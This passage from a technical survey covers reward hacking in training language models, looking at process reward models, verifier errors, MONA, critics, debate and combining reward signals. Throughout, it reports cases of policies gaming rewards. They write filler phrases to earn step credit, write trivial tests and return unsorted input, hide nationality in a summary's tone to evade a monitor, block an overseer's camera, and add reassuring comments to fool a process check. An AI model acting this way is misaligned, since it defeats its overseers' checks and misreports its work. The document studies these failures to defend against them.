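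The results also depend on what the labels mean. If annotators mark every step after the first mistake as wrong, steps 3 to 5 might score 0.1 as well. The flawed solution's sum then falls to 1.3, below the sound solution's, though padding before the mistake would still raise it. Labels from sampled continuations have a different weakness, because they measure how often the model can reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is valid. After step 2 the model has the correct value of 1/4, so nearly every continuation will reach 25%, and the illegal cancellation gets an excellent label.

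### Early comparisons with outcome supervision

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and the trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step in the solution. In one such solution, the model got the right total for two days by doubling the daily total, but the reason it gave was that "there are 2 days in a day".

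A model trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer got the final answer wrong on 23.5% of problems, and a model trained to imitate complete human solutions got it wrong on 22.3%. Their trace error rates differed much more, at 19.8% and 11.4% respectively.

The researchers then trained two kinds of reward model. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave nearly 10,000 step labels. The outcome reward model learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the kind of final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

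They also used both models to train policies. With the process reward model, a program sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. Its trace error was 3.8%, against 3.4% for a policy trained with the outcome reward model, a difference far smaller than the disagreement between annotators. Human step labels brought no measurable benefit over a learned outcome model. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step there rarely helps reach a right answer, whereas manipulating users can help an assistant get good ratings. The training also lasted at most five rounds of imitation, so it optimized the policies only lightly against the reward models.

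In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4, and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

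Obvious mistakes teach a reward model little, so the researchers chose solutions that their current process reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In a smaller simulated version, this method was about 2.6 times as label-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

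For the main test, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model's pick had the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for the most common answer. Scoring solutions by their lowest step score instead of the product of their step scores made little difference (77.6%). The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome, and step labels again gave better results. They attribute the advantage to step labels showing where a mistake is, not just that the solution contains one.

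These results come from selecting among finished answers, which puts less pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it. Picking the best of 1,860 answers amounts to a KL divergence of about 6.5 nats from the fixed model. If that model produces a certain exploit once in a million attempts, selection will almost never encounter it, but training can make a rare exploit common and then refine it. The process reward model did make exploitable errors, such as accepting a plausible counting argument that missed half the cases and a long division that dropped the leading zeros of a repeating decimal. A policy rewarded for such steps would learn to write more of them, producing wrong solutions that read fluently.

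### Training a policy against step scores

During training, the step scores also have to determine how much credit each step gets. The usual method is summation, as in DeepSeekMath's variant of GRPO, which credits a step with its own score and all later ones. To see the effect on the tank problem, put the scores on a scale from −1 to 1, with wrong steps below zero:

| Step | 1 | 2 (wrong) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
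|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credit by summation | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing the rewards gives the wrong step twice as much credit as the correct conclusion, only because more good steps follow it. Training then subtracts a baseline computed from other solutions. If those solutions earn less than 1.6, the bad cancellation becomes more likely.

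Cheng and colleagues proposed the minimum rule in the last row, in a method named PURE. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Earlier steps share the blame because they led to the mistake. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight before the usual summation:

weight of a step = e^(−score/T) / sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps

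At a temperature T of 0.1, the worst step gets nearly all the weight, and the rest of the training code needs no changes.

The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three small Qwen models. When they summed the rewards for each solution's steps, training collapsed at training step 25. The reward model gave higher scores to lines that planned the solution than to lines that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

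With the minimum rule and no other reward, the policy improved for more than 200 training steps. It matched the accuracy of a policy rewarded for correct final answers in about 30% as many training steps. But at training step 270, the scores for its solution steps rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each solution step using only the text up to that point, so a polite phrase can score well because it contains no mathematical error. In another run, with a different baseline, the policy ended up putting its whole solution into one very long step, so its steps could no longer be scored separately. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone broke down in some way.

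Cheng and colleagues could prevent the breakdown by also rewarding correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. This mixture had the best average benchmark score on all three base models. On the strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 when only final answers were rewarded, though nearly all of that lead came from one benchmark. Later sections compare other ways of combining step scores with outcomes, such as counting the steps only when the answer is right.

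The mixture also failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361 the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and within five updates training had collapsed. Giving these solutions no outcome reward hardly helped, because the policy shifted to forms of repetition that the detector missed. The process reward model's training data contained no such text, and neither reward penalized it.

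DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had already tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and dropped them, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's history. The company had three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a retraining pipeline. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format.

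The last of these reasons applies to learned rewards in general. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores could improve while the policy got worse at complex reasoning. PURE's results support DeepSeek's experience with process rewards used alone, but they also suggest that a small number of checkable answers can make such rewards usable for longer. The difficulty of defining and judging a step is more specific to process supervision, and better credit assignment does not address it.

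### Which verifier errors a policy exploits

In mathematics, researchers usually lack a perfect judge of each step, so they can't measure exactly how far a policy's reasoning has drifted. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task that allows this measurement. A program decides whether to allow or block a request to use a software tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. The policy must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because only 124,416 combinations of feature values exist, a second program can check them all and list every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. An explanation's true score rises when it cites features in these sets and falls when it cites irrelevant ones.

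The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against deliberately flawed verifiers, while the exact one recorded the true score. One flawed verifier checked sufficiency, meaning whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. Another measured recall, which is how much of a correct set the explanation included. A third checked only the decision, and others randomly flipped which features counted as cited. Before training, the researchers also measured each verifier's selection error, the rate at which it prefers the worse of two explanations. Where they repeated a run, the table gives both results:

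| Verifier used as reward | Selection error | Reward at end of training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| 5% random flips | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 15% random flips | 0.14 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Decision only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score from 0.73, even though the verifier's own scores were near perfect. Citing all ten features always guarantees the decision, so the policy learned to cite more than it needed. In one run the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, when three might have been enough. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall verifier led to the same behaviour. The medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues'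 experiments were similar in that they mostly rewarded answers for including content.

Random flips at a rate of 15% did about as much harm to the true score, but the reported reward was low, so a developer would have noticed something was wrong. The decision-only verifier failed because almost every explanation stated the right decision. All the answers in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.

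Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it tends to score explanations above their true value. For the same selection error and the same share of informative updates, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.09 and a slight pessimistic bias did no measurable harm. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, hardware and models, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. They could not find out why the effect was smaller. We can therefore be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, especially since no policy had more than about four billion parameters.

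Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error before training and adding a penalty for irrelevant content to any reward for completeness. The sum rule encourages padding with easy lines, and the completeness reward here encourages padding with irrelevant features, because both give credit for additions and don't penalize excess.

### Shown work and private reasoning

The steps in these experiments are part of the answer, and a student who reads a solution needs each line to be valid, however the model arrived at it. But companies often don't show users a model's chain of thought, and developers read it partly as evidence of what the model is doing. Rewarding the steps in a chain of thought may make the reasoning look better without changing the behaviour behind it. A later section covers experiments on penalising chains of thought.

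A written solution may not match the computation that produced it. Uesato and colleagues note that most of a language model's reasoning happens in its network's activations. Similarly, the exact verifier in the tool-access task checks whether the cited features explain the program's decision, not whether the policy used them to reach its own conclusion.

The labelling rules for shown work also fit private reasoning badly. Uesato and colleagues' annotators counted a step as a major mistake if the solution could succeed only by undoing it. A chain of thought may include a failed approach, followed by a return to an earlier step. Backtracking like this is often a good way to solve a hard problem, but the rule would count everything after the abandoned attempt as wrong.

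### Approving actions by their foreseeable merit

Process supervision can also mean judging each action by how sensible it looks when the model takes it, regardless of what happens afterwards. This applies to an agent that edits files or fills in forms, whether or not it writes down any reasoning. The aim is to prevent hacks in which an early action sets up a later one.

Scoring each action is not enough to achieve this. If training still adds later rewards to an early action's credit, the policy can learn a harmless-looking first move that makes cheating easy later on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the credit for an action at step t changes as follows:

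ordinary training: reward at t + reward at t+1 + … + reward at the final step

MONA: immediate reward at t + approval at t

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The policy carries out the whole task. The training program then splits the record into single-action episodes, adds each action's approval to its reward, and updates the policy as usual. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

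In one of three test environments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Suppose a trivial set and a thorough set of tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the model's code passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the model with 1.1 for writing the trivial tests and 0.7 for writing the thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 for writing either set, so the model gains nothing by writing easier tests.

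The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten runs per method, and the results were as expected. When asked to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

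In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored well above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe Welsh applicants favourably and English ones doubtfully, and then to base its decision on the tone. The model trained with MONA stayed near 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. The penalty seems to have mattered little, since the model still concealed nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's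 reward.

The remaining environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. In the researchers' released data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes by the end of ordinary training. With MONA, it cheated in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

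These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task from each summary and used its result as the approval. The hack came back because the policy learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary. Step labels from sampled continuations also depend on outcomes, so a process reward model trained on them would not be a safe source of approval for MONA.

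MONA also limits a system's capability, because it gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. An example is move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts at the time. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly optimised MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary training doesn't tie performance to an expert's ability in this way. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still find and fix.

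MONA also does not stop a hack that fits within one action. A model can still return memorised answers to the visible tests, or describe a bad action persuasively to the overseer. Developers have to choose steps small enough to evaluate reliably, but smaller steps leave the policy less able to plan ahead on its own.

The camera experiment computed approval from a known ideal policy, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, instead trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has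 no opportunity to cheat, so the experiment leaves open whether learned approval would prevent hacking in an agent that could do the task well.

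## Using AI models to help evaluate answers

A person or model that can't find a flaw will label a bad answer as good, and any reward learned from that label will repeat the mistake. AI assistance can help because a flaw is often much easier to check than to find. Suppose a program sorts most lists correctly but loses duplicate values. A reviewer might read the code several times without noticing. If an assistant reports that the program turns the list 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3, the reviewer can run the program once on that list to check, without having to trust the assistant.

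Many flaws can't be checked this easily. Confirming that a medical answer is misleading, or that an experiment has a hidden confound, may take as much expertise as noticing the problem did. The reviewer then has to decide how much to trust the assistant.

### Critique, debate and written principles

The main forms of assistance differ in how much they leave to the reviewer:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
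|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A prompt and an answer | A list of flaws | A human or a judge who reads the answer and the critique |
| Debate | A prompt and one or more answers | Arguments for and against | A human or a judge, usually less capable than the debaters |
| AI feedback under written principles | A prompt, usually two answers, and a principle | A preference or a score | The AI model, applying principles that people wrote |

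Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The proposal works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would give an honest debater the advantage even when the judge knows less than either side.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, made AI feedback under written principles widely known. A model reads two answers and a principle, such as "prefer the less harmful answer", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. People influence the result by writing the principles, without having to read each answer. Rubrics apply the same idea with criteria for a single prompt, so the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues measured are a risk here too. Developers also use AI judges to watch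 for cheating during training, which a later section covers.

### Early critics and invented flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise answers and showed its criticisms to human raters. The raters reported more flaws at every level of severity, without taking noticeably longer, and gave the answers lower ratings. The largest increase was in minor flaws, and the criticisms helped more with omissions than with factual errors. Raters edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted, which could mean that the criticisms were good or that the raters did not examine them closely.

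OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on code containing naturally occurring language model errors. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

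CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a human and CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer false ones, so people helped by filtering out some of its false claims.

Filtering out a critic's false reports becomes more important as a policy improves. Suppose a critic reports a flaw in 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones. If half of 100 answers are bad, it reports 40 real flaws and 10 false ones. If training raises the share of good answers to 90%, the same critic reports 8 real flaws and 18 false ones. A judge that accepts every report would deny reward to 18 good answers to catch 8 bad ones. Another model can check the critic's claims, as the section on retraining evaluators describes.

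Developers often train a critic by rewarding it when another model uses its critique to write a correct answer, but this can leave the critic poor at telling good answers from bad. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three versions of this reward on grade-school mathematics. Two produced an overly cautious critic, which protected correct answers but did little to get wrong ones fixed. The third gave a reward of 1.0 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. It produced an aggressive critic, which got more wrong answers fixed but also caused some correct ones to become wrong. In every version, the critic got better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

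Xi and colleagues instead trained the critic in two stages. They first rewarded it only for correctly judging whether an answer was right, then also for successful revisions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method improved performance by 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks. Both stages need known correct answers, so developers can't directly train a critic this way in the fields where they most lack a reliable evaluator.

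### When debate improves a judge's labels

In many early debate experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate could help simply because the debaters quoted the relevant lines, and its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the case that matters more for reward labels, where the judge sees the whole problem and answer but is less capable than the model that wrote the answer.

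The stronger model acts as both a proposer, which writes an answer and argues for it, and a critic, which examines the answer and states whether it agrees. After two rounds of speeches, the weaker model labels the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. They did not assign either role a position to defend, because doing so can make consultancy look artificially weak.

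The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer the rule behind some example grids and apply it to a new one. Tests or hidden solutions showed which answers were correct, so the researchers could check every label. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers:

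F1 for a class = 2 × answers in the class labelled rightly / (2 × answers in the class labelled rightly + all wrong labels)

If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In the table, the last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict, first with consultancy and then with debate:

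| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Verdicts the judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
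| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy then worked better.

Where debate helped, the rate of false passes, in which the judge accepts a wrong answer, fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The rate of false alarms, in which the judge rejects a correct answer, stayed about the same. A proposer arguing alone makes the judge more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. A critic can give the judge a specific reason to reject an answer, such as an input that makes a program fail. Elasky and colleagues consider false passes the worse error because they reward a policy for flawed work. False alarms also do some harm because they can make good answers less likely, but a policy can't raise its reward by exploiting them.

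Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, so its verdict gave the judge no new information. The critic in all five pairings was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

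The other condition is that the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it checked 82% of correct verdicts without a critic and 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. The successful judges did their own checking, and their macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself. Five pairings are also too few to separate the conditions' effects from a general effect of capability.

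In 94–99% of cases in the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as it did after a full debate. Once a judge has checked a specific objection, more argument rarely changes the result. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit there came from independent criticism, not just more computation. The debates also showed that another coding benchmark's tests did not match its instructions, so critics can help developers find errors in an outcome reward.

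The researchers measured the accuracy of labels but did not train a policy on them. The critics' remaining errors were mostly approvals of wrong answers, and a policy in training could learn to produce more such answers. The risk may be greater because the proposer and critic were the same model, and Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to accept mistakes like their own. Elasky and colleagues' results support measuring a critic against its judge before using it, but they don't show how long the advantage would last once training began.

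### When people rely too much on the assistant

Human evaluators can also accept what an AI model tells them without testing it properly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants got 55% right at first and 71% after questioning a chatbot. The chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

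In a second study, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a GPT-4-written list of points to investigate. This group got 73% right and the other group 74%. GPT-4's answers were again 75% correct. Ten people who did the research without AI help averaged 73%.

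Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that evidence for any part of an answer made people more confident in its conclusion. The suggested points of investigation may also have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

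Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from another group's experiment, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the earlier success may have come from people answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the chatbot. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what people know.

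Even when an AI rater is more accurate than people overall, people can improve the labels by judging the cases where the AI is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each of which a rater had to judge as accurate or not. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

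Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing the AI rater's work to people. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. Their accuracy on sentences it had misjudged was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters where it was wrong. Showing opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, made no clear difference in either case.

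Elasky and colleagues' conditions may help explain these results. The AI rater was less accurate than people on the sentences that went to them, so its verdict was a poor guide. The quotations still helped because people could examine them without accepting the AI's conclusion. The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had this evidence.

The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted individuals averaged 82.7% accuracy over the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers who test a form of assistance only once, with new raters, may therefore keep using it after it has started to lower accuracy.

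### Overseeing a much stronger model

As the gap between evaluator and policy grows, the evaluator may no longer be able to follow the policy's work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, using the Elo ratings that chess organisations use to predict results. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in eleven games. In the paper's model, skill at a particular oversight game rises with general capability, but is flat for systems that are too weak to play the game and for those that have mastered it. A large gap in general capability can therefore mean a smaller gap in skill at some games.

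They used this model to study a chain of oversight in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for detecting a backdoor in code and 9.4% for a wargame. All four rates fell when the supervised model was stronger.

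Debate did much better than the other games, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the debate questions stayed equally hard as the judges became more capable, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. Developers want oversight for questions that get harder as the policy improves. Better critics might offset some of this difficulty. Earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

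Even experts struggle to agree on which answer is better in some of the work that developers most want to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs of proposals that remained, they estimated that another researcher would agree on which proposal was better 77% of the time.

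The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to rank the models reliably. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. On pairs that answered the same question, some evidence suggests that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal addressed it. A policy trained on such a judge's scores could learn to restate the question well instead of planning better research.

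A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

### Weak critics for strong models

A weak evaluator may still be useful if it only has to suggest what a stronger model should reconsider. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. With Phi-4-mini criticising the larger Phi-4, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test and from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself, but its criticisms helped Qwen3-8B improve from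 43 correct answers (71.7%) to 45 (75.0%).

The experiment didn't include revision without any critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The researchers did test the effect of bad advice. Where they could, they picked a critique that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused it for the model's other answers to the same question. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

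| Task | No critique | Weak model's critiques | Misleading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Science questions | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

On instruction-following tasks, most of the improvement occurred even when the critiques were misleading, which suggests that the second try mattered more than the critique. On science questions, the improvement depended on good critiques.

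Jin and colleagues then used the weak critic to train the strong model. They kept a critique only if it led to a correct revision and passed a check for relevance. A frozen copy of the strong model took the critique as input and calculated a probability for each possible next token at every point in the original answer. The trainable copy learned to match those probabilities without the critique in its input. In each later round, the strong model wrote new answers and the weak model critiqued them, so the critiques addressed the strong model's current mistakes.

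Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% midway through training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The training experiments had no comparison group, such as a model trained on its own correct revisions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic.

Unlike a policy trained on a judge's scores, the strong model is not rewarded for producing output the critic favors. But the method uses known correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, so it avoids the hardest part of oversight. Without those answers, developers would need an evaluator that could tell when a stronger model's revision was an improvement.

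## Rules for combining several signals into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so a developer with test results, step scores and reward model scores has to combine them. The rule for combining them determines whether a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another.

### One example under seven rules

Suppose a coding task has three signals, each between 0 and 1. T is the test result, P is a process check's score for how the program gets its result, and M is a learned reward model's score. The columns show three answers, with scores listed as (T, P, M). The hack passes by overwriting the tests, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the honest solution.

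| Rule | Reward | Honest success (1, 0.9, 0.8) | Hack (1, 0.2, 0.9) | Honest failure (0, 0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all weights 1 | T + P + M | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Product | T × P × M | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Minimum | lowest of T, P, M | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gate | T if P is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint, with λ = 3 | T + λ × (P − 0.5) | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Filter | T, but drop passing answers with P below 0.5 | 1 | dropped | 0 |
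| Routing to tests | T | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Routing to reward model | M | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With a constraint, developers maximise one signal while keeping the average of a second above a floor, here 0.5. The training program raises λ, the second signal's weight, while that average is below the floor and lowers it otherwise. Routing uses one signal for each type of task, such as tests for code and a reward model for essays, so no other signal corrects its mistakes. Every other rule ranks the honest success first.

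But training compares answers within a group, and a hard problem may produce no honest success. In a group of one hack and three honest failures, the sum gives a mean reward of 1.575 and puts the hack 0.525 above it, so training reinforces the hack. The product and the minimum put the hack much closer to the mean, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels this difference. All three rules give the hack an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rule that gives hacks only a small reward can still reinforce them as strongly as one that gives them a large reward.

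If an honest success replaces one of the failures, the hack scores just below the group's mean under the product and the minimum, but still 0.2 above it under the sum.

The gate gives all four answers in the original group a reward of zero, so they provide no training signal. The filter has the same effect because it leaves three failures with equal rewards. Neither rule reinforces the hack or makes it less likely. The constraint with λ = 3 does make the hack less likely, because it scores the hack below the failures. However, this group's average process score of 0.575 already satisfies the floor. If other groups look similar, λ falls, and below λ = 2 the hack again scores above the failures. A constraint on the average therefore allows some hacks, as long as other answers have high enough process scores to offset them.

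Developers could also fix the sum by giving the process score a weight above 2.4, so that the hack scores lower than the honest failure. But a heavier weight increases the incentive to exploit the process check. After Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of their step scores, their training runs collapsed.

### What one false pass does

If a reassuring comment above the fake test function raises the hack's process score from 0.2 to 0.8, the hack earns exactly the same reward as the honest success under each rule, with a sum of 2.7, a product of 0.72, a minimum of 0.8 and a gated reward of 1. In the group with three failures, the gate now gives the hack an advantage of +1.73 instead of 0, so the policy learns to write the comment.

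A stricter rule therefore makes rewarded hacks rarer at first, but it doesn't reduce the reward for a hack that passes. The reward model doesn't protect against this because it scored the hack above the alternatives from the start, and a panel of checks with shared errors would have the same problem.

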